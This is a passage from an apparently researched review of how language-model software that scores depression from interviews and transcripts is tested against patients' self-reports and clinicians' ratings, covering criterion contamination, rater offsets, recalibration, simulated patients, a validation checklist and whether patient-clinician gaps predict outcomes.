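Sadeghi and colleagues had both kinds of label for the same people, 128 Germans with a depressive disorder and 128 healthy controls. They trained models to predict each score from video of participants' faces during smartphone tasks. They measured accuracy with a concordance coefficient, which is like a correlation but also penalizes offsets. The best concordance was 0.29 for the HAM-D and between 0.31 and 0.36 for three questionnaires. The tasks that worked best differed between scales. Sadeghi and colleagues suggest that the HAM-D reflects cues beyond self-perception and facial movement, which may be true, but chance could explain much of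 the difference, because they tried 20 combinations of task and condition for each scale and the results varied widely between subsets of the data.

Their models also learned to separate depressed from healthy people, using either clinicians' diagnoses from a structured interview or a PHQ-8 cut-off of 10. On 56 people from E-DAIC, the best models reached AUCs of 0.70 and 0.69. The choice of label made no visible difference, but with only 17 depressed people, the test could have detected only a large one.

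Self-report labels can be unstable. On the PHQ-8, which participants completed at home, 31 of the 128 controls scored 10 or more. On the PHQ-9 in the laboratory, only one did, although it has the same eight questions plus another. A different day, a different setting or the way the researchers chose the controls could each explain the difference. Whatever the cause, training a model on the home scores would teach it to rate about a quarter of these healthy people as depressed.

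### When the interview contains the answer

Another problem with a clinician's label is that it can inflate results if the model reads the same interview that the clinician scored. Li, Hussain and colleagues (2025) tested the size of this effect in *"Mirror" Large Language Model Evaluations of Depression are Criterion Contaminated*. They call a test a mirror when the same questions produced both the text and the score.

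The participants, 110 university students, first filled in questionnaires, including the PHQ-9. Trainee clinical psychologists then interviewed each student twice in one sitting. The first interview was a life history, with broad questions about school, relationships, sleep, health and plans. The second was diagnostic and consisted of ten yes-or-no questions about the DSM-5 symptoms of depression and the distress they caused. The interviewer's score was the number of yeses.

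Three language models then read the transcripts, one interview at a time. For each of the ten questions, each model had to find evidence from the past two weeks, answer yes or no and rate its confidence. Li and colleagues also gave the models the PHQ-9's questions and compared the models' estimates with the students' own answers.

| Correlation | GPT-4 Turbo | GPT-4o | LLaMA-3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
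| Diagnostic interview, with the interviewer's score | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.88 |
| Life history, with the interviewer's score | 0.57 | 0.56 | 0.63 |
| Diagnostic interview, with the PHQ-9 | 0.53 | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| Life history, with the PHQ-9 | 0.55 | 0.49 | 0.51 |

Given the diagnostic interview, the models reproduced the interviewer's score almost perfectly. But they predicted the PHQ-9 no better from that interview than from the life history, and Li and colleagues summarize both correlations as about 0.54. The diagnostic interview had a large advantage only when the score to predict came from the same conversation.

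Psychologists call this criterion contamination, where the outcome a test should predict is based partly on the same information as the test. Here, when a student says yes to a question about tiredness, the interviewer adds a point, and the model finds the yes in the transcript and adds a point too. Their agreement shows that the model can find a yes, not that the student was tired. If the student misunderstood the question, both scores contain the same mistake. Random errors like this would normally average out, but here they are in the text, where a model can copy them.

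The interviewer's score correlated 0.58 with the PHQ-9. If the models had learned nothing from the diagnostic interview except what the interviewer wrote down, their correlation with the PHQ-9 should be about 0.90 × 0.58, or 0.52, which is almost exactly what Li and colleagues found. For the life history, the same calculation gives only 0.33 for GPT-4 Turbo, but the actual correlation was 0.55. The life history must have contained something related to the PHQ-9 that the interviewer's ten yes-or-no answers missed. This might be severity, since the ten-item score was crude and had an internal consistency of only 0.66. It might also be a student's habit of describing everything as hard, which would affect both the life history and the questionnaire.

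The diagnostic interview predicted the PHQ-9 somewhat better than the other interview did on rank correlations, which depend only on the order of the scores (0.58 to 0.62, against 0.47 to 0.55). The sample was also mostly healthy, with an average of 1.8 symptoms out of ten. The PHQ-9 is independent of the interviewer but still depends on the student, who was in the same mood for all three measures. Still, these limitations seem unlikely to explain a drop from 0.90 to about 0.5.

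On the life history, the models often mistakenly counted distress that was already over, because students talked about getting better or about a family history of mental illness. Other errors were not the models' fault. For example, one student described a healthy appetite in the life history, then reported a change in appetite in the diagnostic interview.

Li and colleagues conclude that a mirror test measures reliability (how well a second rater agrees with the first), while a test on separate language measures validity. On that view, the correlation of 0.867 that Fodor and colleagues reported for their MADRS pipeline measures reliability, because the reviewers and the software rated the same recordings. A trial needs this kind of evidence from software that checks how raters scored their interviews, but that evidence doesn't establish that the software would recognize depression in an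 ordinary conversation.

Results with separate language are lower but not poor. In *Scalable, context-sensitive psychiatric assessment with large language models and brief diaries*, language models rated short spoken diaries, and their ratings correlated 0.42 on average with people's self-reports. Earlier studies found about the same agreement between people's self-reports and ratings by others who knew them.

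### When the conversation contradicts the questionnaire

The largest recent study of this kind used conversations with Ash, a mental health chatbot, that were not arranged as assessments. Tieleman and colleagues, who work for Ash's maker, Slingshot AI, studied 3,953 users who had filled in the PHQ-9 before their first conversation and exchanged at least ten messages in their first week. Most were unwell, with an average score of 16 and 82% scoring 10 or more.

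The researchers adapted an open language model to read a user's first week of messages and estimate their PHQ-9 total. They trained it on 3,111 users. Because few of them had low scores, the researchers added 2,413 users who had no questionnaire score, with scores estimated by another language model or an earlier version of their own. On 422 users kept out of training, the estimates correlated 0.67 with the PHQ-9 and were off by four points on average. The AUC at the cut-off of 10 was 0.88.

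The estimates bunched toward the middle of the scale. The model placed only one of the 29 test users with minimal depression (a score of 0 to 4) in the right band, and its estimates for this group were off by 6.4 points on average. This pattern alone is not evidence that these users were more depressed than they reported, though some may have been. In a group that averages 16, a model with a correlation of 0.67 should place someone who scored 2 at about 10.

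To estimate how many of the questionnaire scores were wrong, Tieleman and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.8, a general-purpose language model, 750 training transcripts and each user's PHQ-9 answers. They asked it to find the strongest evidence for and against each score, then judge whether the conversation supported the score, contradicted it or was inconclusive.

| PHQ-9 band | Transcripts | Share contradicted |
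|---|---|---|
| Minimal (0–4) | 51 | 33.3% |
| Mild (5–9) | 180 | 20.6% |
| Moderate (10–14) | 178 | 2.8% |
| Moderately severe (15–19) | 167 | 2.4% |
| Severe (20–27) | 174 | 7.5% |
| All | 750 | 10.1% |

Of the roughly 76 contradicted scores, 54 were below 10, the usual cut-off. If the audit is right, nearly a quarter of the users who scored below 10 described something clearly different in conversation. Careless answering probably explains some of the contradictions, since 13 of the 51 people in the minimal band marked every item zero.

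The audit's verdicts come from a language model, and Tieleman and colleagues don't describe any check of them by clinicians. People also go to a mental health chatbot to talk about what is wrong, so most conversations will contain evidence of distress and few will contain evidence of its absence. That alone would make low scores look contradicted more often than high ones. Most of the conversations also took place after the questionnaire, and a user could have got worse in between. All the researchers own shares in the company, and a high rate of faulty questionnaires makes their model's errors look less serious and strengthens the case for software that replaces the questionnaire. The audit is good evidence that some labels are wrong, but the figure of 33.3% rests on 17 people and is a rough guide at best.

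In the South Korean study *DepressLLM*, Moon, Lee and colleagues (2025) recorded 3,699 people recalling one happy and one painful memory, and fine-tuned language models to predict their PHQ-9 scores from the transcripts. They then picked out 16 people for whom the model's prediction was very confident but conflicted with the questionnaire score. Two psychiatrists read these cases independently. Both agreed with the model in 12 cases, and they disagreed with each other in the other four.

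The psychiatrists suggested that people whose PHQ-9 scores seemed too low might express distress through bodily complaints, have little awareness of their own moods, or be resigned to feeling bad. One participant had remarked that surely everyone was like this.

This is weaker support for the model than it looks. Both psychiatrists belonged to the research team, and they saw the model's explanation when they judged its prediction. They read the same text as the model and didn't interview anyone, so a misleading story would have misled them as well as the model. The review also covered only cases in which the model and the questionnaire disagreed, so it can't show how often the psychiatrists would have rejected a score when the model and the questionnaire agreed.

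The psychiatrists' comments are less favourable to the model than the count is. In several of the 12 cases, they agreed that the person was depressed but added that the story revealed little about the person's current mood. One participant had talked about a son who had died, and a psychiatrist thought the model had given too much weight to words that any grieving parent would use. Some of the disagreements were also small, because the cut-off was 5 and the cases included people who scored 5 or 6 but whom the model and both psychiatrists considered well.

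A model trained on PHQ-9 scores can be right about a participant whose own PHQ-9 score is wrong. The model has learned from thousands of people, and if most of those who talk like the participant report their symptoms accurately, its estimate can correct the participant's mistake. It can't do this when everyone who talks that way makes the same mistake. If resigned people generally score themselves too low, the model will learn to score them too low.

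Sometimes people hide their symptoms in the text as well, and then no label will help. In *Large Language Models and Text Embeddings for Detecting Depression and Suicide*, a language model read patients' answers to sentence-completion tests and missed depression in a patient who was trying to present a positive image.

### Which label to choose

Self-report labels suit software that replaces a questionnaire. They are easy to collect by the thousand, they record the patient's own view, and no rater's habits affect them. But if patients are willing to fill in the PHQ-9, a model that predicts their scores adds little. It is most useful for people who have stopped answering, and Tieleman and colleagues cite evidence that those who are more depressed, or not improving, tend to stop sooner. However, the model is trained only on scores from people who did answer, so its accuracy for the others is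 unknown. The link between language and self-report can also differ between groups. In one study that Tieleman and colleagues cite, depression scores estimated from Facebook posts had a correlation with self-reported scores of 0.39 among White participants and 0.13 among Black participants.

Clinician labels are worth their cost when the software has to stand in for a clinician's rating, as in a drug trial. A clinician can ask follow-up questions and leave out symptoms that have another cause. If two raters with a reliability of 0.80 score every interview, their average has a reliability of 0.89, but averaging doesn't remove errors the raters share. In *Benchmarking large language models against practicing clinicians on psychopathological assessment*, 108 early-career clinicians rated recordings of simulated interviews. Pairs of clinicians disagreed 35.5% of the time, and as a group they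 tended to see symptoms that a panel of experts did not. When raters share an error like this, a panel's consensus is a better label, but it costs more. To avoid criterion contamination, developers should also test the model on a different conversation from the one the clinician rated.

A developer with both scores for the same patients can train one model to predict each of them separately. It would be a mistake to average them into a single label first, because the average contains half of each rater's bias and no trace of their disagreement. With separate predictions on a common scale, severity cancels out of the difference:

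predicted gap = E[self-report bias | X] − E[clinician bias | X]

The predicted gap between patients' and clinicians' scores shows which ways of talking go with disagreement, but not which rater is wrong. The main obstacle is that few datasets contain both scores, and those that do are small. Developers can still train a model to predict each score on the patients who have it, but they need some patients with both scores to check the predicted gap.

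It is also useful to train a model on one label and test it against the other. Li, He and Wu (2026) do this in *LONGCOUNSEL-8*, using language models to write 7,749 series of five counseling sessions with simulated clients. Each session has a preset PHQ-8 state and a self-report that the simulated client filled in afterward. Models are trained on the self-reports and scored against the preset states. However, the simulated clients are too accurate. Their self-reports differ from the preset totals by only 0.3 to 0.5 points on average, so the benchmark contains almost none of the bias found in real patients' answers.

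The last option is to predict a later event, such as a relapse, a hospital admission or a return to work. Neither rater's current answers determine the event, so it can serve as a third source of evidence. But these events are slow to occur and often rare, and they measure the consequences of an illness more than its severity. Treatment also distorts them. If a clinic spots a very ill patient and prevents an admission, the model learns from that case to predict low risk for patients who talk in a similar way.

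Later outcomes can also be biased. *Hierarchical Bayesian Models to Mitigate Systematic Disparities in Prediction with Proxy Outcomes* (2024) notes that even suicide rates can be systematically distorted. It proposes modeling how the recorded outcome relates to the true one, instead of treating them as the same. That requires some evidence about the true outcome, which in psychiatry usually means relying again on patients and clinicians.

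## Testing the software as a third rater

Like any other rater, an automated rater tends to score higher or lower than other raters and makes random errors. Until someone has measured both, its score can't settle a disagreement between patient and clinician. Suppose a patient scores 9 on the PHQ-8, a clinician rates the depression as moderate, and a program gives a PHQ-8 score of 14 based on the interview transcript. If the program gives everyone about five points more than they give themselves, its 14 means the same as the patient's 9 and doesn't support the clinician's rating.

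### 880 raters, 189 interviews

Lin used the 189 DAIC-WOZ interviews to test how much a score depends on the software and how much on the patient. The raters were 11 open language models, each set up in 80 ways, for a total of 880 raters. Lin instructed the models to fill in the PHQ-8 for the participant, to rate as an experienced psychiatrist would, or to count only symptoms the participant had explicitly reported. The input was either the whole conversation or the participant's words alone. The models answered in digits or letters, either symptom by symptom or with a single total. Any developer has to make these choices.

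Each rater flagged the participants it scored at 10 or more. Lin compared the results with the participants' own PHQ-8 scores, which were 10 or more for 57 of the 189 (30.2%).

Stable differences between participants accounted for 10.5% of the variation in scores, and the choice of model for 30.0%. Another 15.8% arose because the answer format affected some models more than others. Even together, all the components that involve the participant account for only 31% of the variation. If the raters had agreed, nearly all of it would have come from differences between participants.

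Of the 880 raters, 540 had an AUC of at least 0.70, a common standard for acceptable accuracy. Two raters drawn at random from these 540 gave opposite decisions for 40% of participants on average, compared with 50% if they had decided by coin flip. Half of all 880 raters flagged one participant who had scored only 5 on the PHQ-8, and no participant got the same decision from every rater. Lin repeated the analysis on 86 new interviews from the extended collection and again found 40% disagreement.

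These figures depend on which raters are in the pool, and Lin deliberately included a wide range. Some had AUCs as low as 0.34, which is worse than guessing. A group of 44 raters with sensible settings, chosen without regard to their results, disagreed on 31% of participants. The 75 raters whose AUC, sensitivity and specificity were all at least 0.70 disagreed on only 12%. But Lin picked those 75 by their results on the same participants, and raters that all match the questionnaire at its cut-off have to match one another fairly well.

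The models were also small, with at most 21 billion parameters, because the license for the interviews required Lin to process them locally. The models answered without reasoning first. Larger models ranked participants better, so the strongest current models would probably disagree less, though Lin doesn't say by how much.

### How an offset changes decisions

Lin's clearest example compares the models Qwen2.5 7B and Mistral 7B at their typical settings. The figures are for 100 people like those in the study, 30 of whom score 10 or more on the PHQ-8.

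| | Qwen2.5 7B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.81 | 0.80 |
| People flagged | 24 | 80 |
| Positives found | 16 | 29 |
| Positives missed | 14 | 1 |
| Others wrongly flagged | 8 | 51 |

AUC shows no difference between these models, but a clinic using Qwen would miss nearly half of the people it was looking for, while one using Mistral would have to follow up four in every five people.

The AUC depends only on how a rater ranks people. If a rater adds six points to every score, the ranking and the AUC stay the same, but everyone who would have scored between 4 and 9 now reaches the cut-off of 10. Lin measured each rater's offset from people's own PHQ-8 scores. Across all 880 raters, a curve based on the offset alone explained 91% of the variation in the share of people flagged. Near the middle of that curve, each extra point of offset raised the share flagged by about 13 percentage points.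 The link is partly arithmetic, since the same scores determine both the offset and the share flagged.

Trivial choices can create an offset. When Lin reversed the answer letters, so that A meant "nearly every day" instead of "not at all", the share flagged moved by a median of 21 percentage points, and by 85 in the worst case. Telling the models to count only explicitly reported symptoms lowered the typical share flagged by 27 points. When Lin ran one model, Qwen2.5 7B, in a compressed form with different supporting software, a median of 21% of its decisions changed.

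Stronger models have offsets too. In ADAPTS, Vail and colleagues compared five models' scores with those of trained human raters. On the HAM-D, Claude Sonnet had a consistency ICC of 0.83, which ignores offsets, and an absolute-agreement ICC of 0.76, which counts them. Together with its typical error, these figures imply an offset of nearly three points. Gemini Pro's offset was about two. On the HAM-A, Llama Scout 4 was off by 16.6 points on average, with a consistency ICC of 0.62 and an absolute-agreement ICC of 0.21.

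Vail and colleagues tried to reduce the errors by adding expert raters' HAM-D conventions to the instructions. The average HAM-D error fell for two models and rose for the other three. Their abstract reports absolute agreement of 0.877 after this change, but in the results table that figure is the ordinary correlation for DeepSeek R1. DeepSeek R1's absolute agreement was 0.774, the same as before, and the highest for any model was 0.844.

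### What 40 labelled patients can repair

An offset is easy to remove if some local patients have both a software score and a trusted one. Lin drew 40 participants at random, used their PHQ-8 scores to reset each rater's cut-off, and tested the new cut-offs on everyone else, repeating this 200 times. The most balanced method set each cut-off so that the rater flagged as many of the 40 as had scored 10 or more on the PHQ-8. Average accuracy rose from 61% to 75%, and disagreement between raters fell from 40% to 20%.

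This is a big improvement for so little work, but 75% is only slightly better than a rater would do by flagging nobody, since about 70% of the participants scored below 10. Adjusting scores by linear regression cut disagreement further, to 16%, but the typical rater then found only 42% of the positives. A cut-off chosen to catch at least 80% of the positives among the 40 caught 78% of those in the rest of the sample, but disagreement rose to 27%.

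Recalibration can't change the order in which a rater ranks people, and the raters ranked them differently. Lin had each rater pick the same number of its highest scorers. Two raters with AUCs of at least 0.70 still decided differently about 18% of participants, and 30% of the people on one rater's list were missing from the other's. If a clinic had 30 assessment appointments to fill, about nine of the people chosen would be different if it changed the software. Using 80 labelled participants instead of 40 left the disagreement at 20%.

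Not every correction carried over to new interviews. Lin subtracted offsets measured on the original interviews, where a person had operated the interviewer, from scores on the 86 new ones, where both the interviewer and the transcription were automatic. The typical share of participants flagged fell from 51% to 23%, below the 34% who had scored 10 or more. Cut-offs matched to the share of positives did better, flagging 37%.

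Forty patients also give only a rough estimate of the offset. The ADAPTS figures for Claude and Gemini imply that the difference between software and human scores has a standard deviation of almost 4 points on the HAM-D, so the estimate could easily be a point too high or too low.

Subtracting an offset only works if the rater is wrong by the same amount at every severity. *SIGMA*, a model trained to predict PHQ-8 scores from E-DAIC interviews, scored people with totals of 0 to 4 about 2.4 points too high and people with totals of 10 to 19 about 2.4 points too low. Its AUC was 0.89, but at the usual cut-off it missed 10 of the 21 people who had scored 10 or more. Trying to choose a better cut-off on 56 other interviews did not improve the results. Correcting errors of this kind requires stretching the scores, and there must be enough patients at both ends of the scale to estimate by how much.

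### How software compares with clinicians

A developer can argue that human raters have offsets and random errors too, so the software should be judged against how much clinicians disagree among themselves. *Benchmarking large language models against practicing clinicians on psychopathological assessment* made this comparison with 10 models and 108 clinicians, most of them psychiatrists in training. A trained actor played three patients, one each with depression, mania and schizophrenia. For each interview, the raters judged 100 symptoms as present, absent or not assessable, and a panel of three senior psychiatrists agreed on the correct answers. The clinicians watched videos, while the models had only transcripts. The table gives the share of correct answers.

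| Interview | Clinicians, average | Clinicians, range | GPT-5.1 | Ten models, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Depression | 0.79 | 0.36–0.89 | 0.81 | 0.70 |
| Mania | 0.68 | 0.37–0.83 | 0.76 | 0.65 |
| Schizophrenia | 0.58 | 0.36–0.79 | 0.60 | 0.50 |

GPT-5.1, the best model, did about as well as an average clinician in this group. Its largest lead was in mania, but that lead was not significant after correction for the number of tests. The researchers chose GPT-5.1 after seeing how all 10 models performed on these same interviews, so its figures are probably a little too good. The average model was worse than the average clinician in all three interviews.

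The clinicians did better as a group than individually. Their most common answer was wrong for 69 of the 300 judgments, compared with 84 for GPT-5.1, whose answers were a majority vote over three runs. A hospital that can get several clinicians to rate a patient would still do better with them than with GPT-5.1, at least if the clinicians can see the patient.

The clinicians and GPT-5.1 also made different kinds of mistakes. In 44 of their 69 errors, the clinicians marked a symptom as present or absent when the panel thought the interview gave too little information to tell. GPT-5.1's most common error, 28 of its 84, was to call a symptom "not assessable" when the panel considered it absent.

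A clinic can fix excessive caution more easily than a wrong "present" rating, because staff can ask a follow-up question about an unanswered item, while the wrong rating goes into the patient's record. But the HAM-D and PHQ-9 have no "not assessable" option, so software that has to produce a total must give every item a number. Scoring an unassessed item zero would be as misleading as a human rater scoring zero for a question they never asked.

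Agreement with clinicians was higher when the software rated psychiatrists' notes. In *Measuring Depression Severity With Clinical Global Impression–Severity Scale Scores From Clinical Notes*, Li, Zirikly and colleagues (2026) had three psychiatrists rate overall severity from 1 to 7 based on 77 notes on depressed patients. Weighted kappa, which penalizes large disagreements more than small ones, was 0.77 to 0.78 between psychiatrists and 0.85 between GPT-4o and the psychiatrists' average.

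That comparison favors the software, because an average of three people contains less random error than any one of them. Against individual psychiatrists, GPT-4o's kappa ranged from 0.70 to 0.83, depending on the psychiatrist and the instructions, which is roughly the level of agreement among the psychiatrists themselves. Another model, Llama 4, reached only 0.70 against the average. GPT-4o's kappa was 0.72 on notes shorter than the median of about 1,000 words and 0.92 on longer ones. The psychiatrist who wrote each note had already decided what to record, so Li and colleagues measured how well a model recovers a clinical judgment, not whether it could have made one from the patient's own words.

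### What a transcript leaves out

Nine of the 100 symptoms in the comparison with 108 clinicians depend on observation, among them blunted affect (a lack of visible emotion), restlessness and odd mannerisms. Across the three interviews, GPT-5.1 rated them "not assessable" 63% of the time, compared with 3.9% for individual clinicians, who had the video. GPT-5.1 got none of the nine right for the patient with schizophrenia. Excluding the nine symptoms raised its accuracy from 0.60 to 0.66 in that interview, from 0.76 to 0.81 in the mania interview and from 0.81 to 0.85 in the depression interview.

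Interviews with real patients gave a similar result. *Using Large Language Models to Measure Symptom Severity in Patients At Risk for Schizophrenia* (Chen, Horga and Escola, 2025) compared a model's scores on the Brief Psychiatric Rating Scale, which has 24 items rated from 1 to 7, with clinicians' ratings of 409 patients. The model's scores were closer to the clinicians' on symptoms that patients report, such as guilt, than on symptoms that clinicians observe. The difference was significant for semi-structured interviews, in which the interviewer asks about a set list of topics, but not for open conversations.

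Open conversations caused a larger problem because nobody had asked about many of the symptoms. The model scored these interviews 10.4 points too low on average. The lowest possible total is 24 and the patients' average was 38, so the model missed about three-quarters of the points above the minimum. For the semi-structured interviews, its average was 36, close to the clinicians' average.

Chen and colleagues also report the share of items on which model and clinician were within one point of each other. The median share was 0.88 for open conversations and 0.84 for semi-structured interviews, so the open conversations look slightly better by this measure, even though the model scored them far too low. Most patients lack most symptoms, and a rater that gives low scores to everything will therefore usually be within a point of the clinician.

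In *SIGMA*, adding sound and video to text barely changed the model's agreement with the PHQ-8. Concordance was 0.746 with text alone and 0.762 with all three, a difference no larger than the one between repeated training runs. Sound alone reached 0.002 and video alone 0.016. However, the model was trained on self-reports, so these results don't show whether video would help software score slowed movement as a clinician does. Testing that would require clinicians' ratings of slowed movement.

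Software also picks up things other than depression. Among Lin's participants who scored below 10, those with more symptoms of post-traumatic stress were flagged by more raters than their PHQ-8 scores predicted. People who talked more were also flagged more often. The typical model had an AUC of 0.59 even when given only the interviewer's half of the conversation. Depression and post-traumatic stress scores correlated 0.84 in this sample, so Lin could not properly test whether the raters tell the two apart.

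### Re-rating disputed interviews

Software that disagrees with a clinician might be right. To check, Vail and colleagues took the interviews on which the software's and the original raters' HAM-D totals differed most, and asked a senior rater with 13 years' experience to rescore the recordings without seeing the earlier ratings. Summed over these interviews, the software's totals differed from the senior rater's by 22 points, and the original raters' by 26.

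A difference of four points is too small to support Vail and colleagues' suggestion that software could correct human ratings. It is consistent with the software and the original raters being about equally wrong. The number of interviews isn't reported, but it must have been small. If the original raters had been wrong by only three points each time, their 26 points of error would have come from about nine interviews, and errors in disputed interviews are normally larger. There was also only one expert, whose own errors are part of both totals. All five researchers work for Deliberate Solutions, the company behind the software.

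Fodor and colleagues, who work for the clinical trials company Clario, ran a larger test of the same idea. Trial sponsors employ reviewers to find interviews that clinicians have scored badly, and the team wanted software to find them first. The software's MADRS scores were good, with an average error of just under three points on a 60-point scale. The team then compared the clinicians' scores with a reference and trained a simple classifier to pick out the faulty ratings. In each test set, about 30 of 305 interviews had faulty ratings.

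| Reference scores | Faulty interviews found | Sound interviews wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Human reviewers' | 24 of 30 | 12 of 275 |
| The software's | 8 of 30 | 36 of 275 |

When the software's scores were the reference, only about one in five flagged interviews was faulty, compared with one in ten of all interviews. Reviewers who checked just the flagged interviews would find faulty ones about twice as fast as by picking at random, but they would miss most of the faulty interviews.

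The comparison is somewhat unfair to the software, because the reviewers had decided which interviews were faulty by looking at the difference between their own scores and the clinicians'. But it also shows that large errors are possible even with a correlation of 0.867. If the software's errors are roughly normal, an average error of three points means that one score in 20 is more than seven points away from the reviewers'. Errors of that size make a clinician's four-point mistake hard to detect. When Fodor and colleagues counted only differences larger than the software's usual error, the results got worse, probably because this also discarded many of the clinicians' real mistakes.

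### Actors and simulated patients

Privacy rules make it hard to test software on real interviews, so many researchers use actors, which also means the correct score is known in advance. Chang, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *A Cautious Integration With AI in the Clinic*, had three senior psychiatric nurses write and act out ten patient roles, each with a planned score on the 21-item version of the HAM-D. ChatGPT scored each transcript three times. The ICC between its average totals and the planned ones was 0.974, compared with 0.992 for the human experts.

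Both figures are higher because the scripts' scores ranged widely, from 2 to 27 points. The experts agreed perfectly with the script on 11 of the 21 items, while ChatGPT did so on two. ChatGPT gave every patient a zero for weight loss, although some scripts included it. It sometimes gave a 3 on insomnia items that only go up to 2, and it added up the total wrongly in 10 of the 30 sessions. Ordinary code can prevent impossible scores and wrong totals, but not missed symptoms. ADAPTS's models also tended to score insomnia too high, so this is worth checking in any similar system.

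Chang and colleagues used a model from 2024, and a newer one would probably do better. The study's design is a more lasting limitation, because a nurse who has made up a patient with a HAM-D score of 17 will probably mention each symptom clearly enough for it to count, whereas real patients forget, contradict themselves and leave things out.

Using language models to play patients is cheaper than hiring actors, but it is a weaker test of the software. *The Average Patient* had 17 models fill in questionnaires as people with a given severity of illness, then compared them with real people who had the same total scores. Among PHQ-9 totals from 15 to 24, every model reported all of the first eight symptoms at least 99% of the time, compared with 47% to 62% of real people. Real people's answers also varied 1.5 to 11 times more than the models', depending on the model and questionnaire. People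 told to feign symptoms answered more like real patients than the models did.

Software has to recognize which symptoms a patient doesn't have. The study tested a program that interviewed simulated patients and rated their symptoms. When the researchers gave each simulated patient a real person's PHQ-9 answers to act out, the program got 96% to 98% of the symptoms right. A program that reported every symptom in every patient would have got 81%. When the researchers told the simulated patients only how severe their depression was, almost all of them had every symptom, so a program that always reported every symptom would have scored as well as the one tested.

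The same simulated patients caused much of the apparent error in the program's severity ratings. The program put only 20% to 26% of them in the stated severity band, compared with 42% to 61% of those with a real person's answers. Models told they were mildly depressed gave a median PHQ-9 total of 12, which is in the moderate range. Using real answers fixed only part of this problem, restoring half to two-thirds of the natural variation.

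Software that conducts its own interviews needs a further test, because it can fail to ask about a symptom. In *Training language models in simulation for psychiatric intake* (Schmidgall, Strother and colleagues, 2026), Google researchers trained a model on simulated patients, then had 32 psychiatrists play patients in text chats with it and with the untrained version. Other psychiatrists graded the transcripts and preferred the trained model in 46 of 60 pairs. They also found that the untrained model had invented details, or recorded answers to questions nobody had discussed, in five of its 60 chats, compared with one for the trained model.

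With simulated patients, the trained model still left out at least one critical question in 60.6% of intakes. In 256 cases designed to provoke unsafe behavior, it underestimated an acute risk 12.9% of the time, down from 30.5% before training. A second rater scoring the transcript of such an interview won't notice an omitted question unless they check for omissions. Schmidgall and colleagues say their system needs further safeguards before anyone tests it on real patients.

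### Checklist before use

Lin recommends five checks before a language model's rating influences care: reporting the range of results from several reasonable setups, choosing one setup in advance, calibrating locally, testing what else the ratings reflect, and treating the system as a new instrument after any change. The list below builds on these checks, with additions from the other studies.

1. Write down the exact model version, instructions, answer format, transcription software and scoring rule. Repeat the tests if any of them changes, especially while tracking the same patients over time.
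2. Score the same interviews with several reasonable setups and count how many patients' decisions change. Include at least one rewording of the instructions. High internal consistency is no substitute, because among Lin's raters it was unrelated to accuracy.
3. Have at least two clinicians rate the same real patients separately. Report the software's agreement with each clinician next to the clinicians' agreement with each other, as limits of agreement in points and not only as a correlation or an AUC.
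4. Test the software on a different conversation from the one the clinician scored, to avoid criterion contamination.
5. Estimate the offset on at least 40 local patients, and plot the errors against severity to see whether one correction fits everyone. Check it again at each new clinic.
6. After recalibration, have the software and the clinician each pick the same number of patients, and count the names that differ.
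7. Leave items that need observation to a person. Make the software mark symptoms that nobody asked about as missing, and find out how often it does.
8. Include patients with post-traumatic stress but little depression, and compare people who talk a lot with people who say little. Run the software on the interviewer's words alone.
9. If real interviews are unavailable, give simulated patients the symptom profiles of real people, and include a dummy rater that reports every symptom.
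10. Let ordinary code check that each item score is possible and add up the total.

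## Testing whether the gap predicts anything

Software that has both a questionnaire score and a clinician's score for a patient can flag large gaps between them. The flag is informative only if the gap is larger than measurement error alone would produce, which is about one standard deviation for typical depression scales. The gap must also predict something that a model containing both scores separately does not.

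The second condition is hard to meet. The difference between the two scores adds nothing to a model that already includes both, so the test is whether their product or squared difference improves the prediction. A study needs about 790 patients to have an 80% chance of detecting a product term that explains 1% of the remaining variation in an outcome. With 224 patients, the chance is about one in three.

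Most of the studies below use simpler methods. They either test whether one rater's score adds information to the other's, or group patients by the size and direction of the gap and compare the groups' outcomes.

### Whether a second rating adds information

In *Self-report and clinician-rated measures of depression severity*, Uher and colleagues used scores from the start of antidepressant treatment to predict scores at the end. The 811 patients, from the GENDEP trial, took escitalopram or nortriptyline. When the clinician's starting score was already in the model, the patient's self-rated starting BDI score explained another 3 to 4% of the variation in the final clinician-rated score. The clinician's starting score explained another 1% of the variation in the final BDI score beyond what the starting BDI score explained.

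The result held in STAR*D, a trial in which 4,041 patients took citalopram. The researchers compared the patient and clinician versions of the QIDS, which have the same items, so the extra information can't have come from asking about different symptoms. They concluded that a full assessment of depression needs both kinds of scale.

That is good evidence for collecting two scores, but not that disagreement matters. If the researchers had added the gap instead of the BDI score, it would have explained the same 3 to 4%. A second rating would also help a little if both raters measured the same thing, because two noisy measurements together are more accurate than one. Suppose that true severity correlates 0.5 with the outcome and each rating has a reliability of 0.75. One rating then explains 18.8% of the variation in the outcome and two explain 21.4%, a gain of 2.7 points (before rounding),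 even though the ratings differ only by measurement error. Much of the gain in GENDEP could have arisen this way.

After recovery, patients' own ratings may add nothing to clinicians' ratings in predicting what happens next. *Broader conceptualization of remission assessed by the remission from depression questionnaire* covers 613 people whose HAM-D scores had fallen to 7 or less. Clinicians might consider these people well when the patients, who may have a broader idea of recovery, do not. But after adjustment for the HAM-D score, the patients' questionnaire scores did not predict who would relapse or still be in remission six months later. They also didn't predict quality of life or use of health care, which don't depend on a clinician's rating of symptoms. A study of this size could have missed a small effect, but probably not a large one.

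### Treatment response

Keller and colleagues tested whether adolescents who disagreed with their clinician at admission did worse later. They compared adolescents who rated their symptoms much higher than the clinician did, those who rated them much lower, and everyone else. On the clinicians' interview scale, the groups did not differ significantly at four or 16 weeks, and group membership explained 2.3% and 2.6% of the variation. On the self-rated BDI-II, the groups differed significantly at both times, and group membership explained 3.6% and 7.2%. At 16 weeks, the adolescents who had rated their symptoms much higher than the clinician did had worse BDI-II scores than the other two groups.

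The BDI-II result is close to what one would expect if the gap predicted nothing beyond the starting BDI-II score. Adolescents in the self-higher group had high BDI-II scores at admission almost by definition, and people who score high once tend to score high again. The group comparison did not adjust for the starting score. Given the baseline correlation of 0.40 between the two scales, the gap correlates about 0.55 with the starting BDI-II score. If that score correlated 0.4 with the score at 16 weeks and nothing else mattered, the gap would explain about 5% of the variation in the 16-week scores.

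The null result on the interview scale isn't decisive either. With about 200 patients, a real effect of 2.3% would reach significance only about half the time. Measurement error also put many adolescents in the wrong group, which weakens any comparison.

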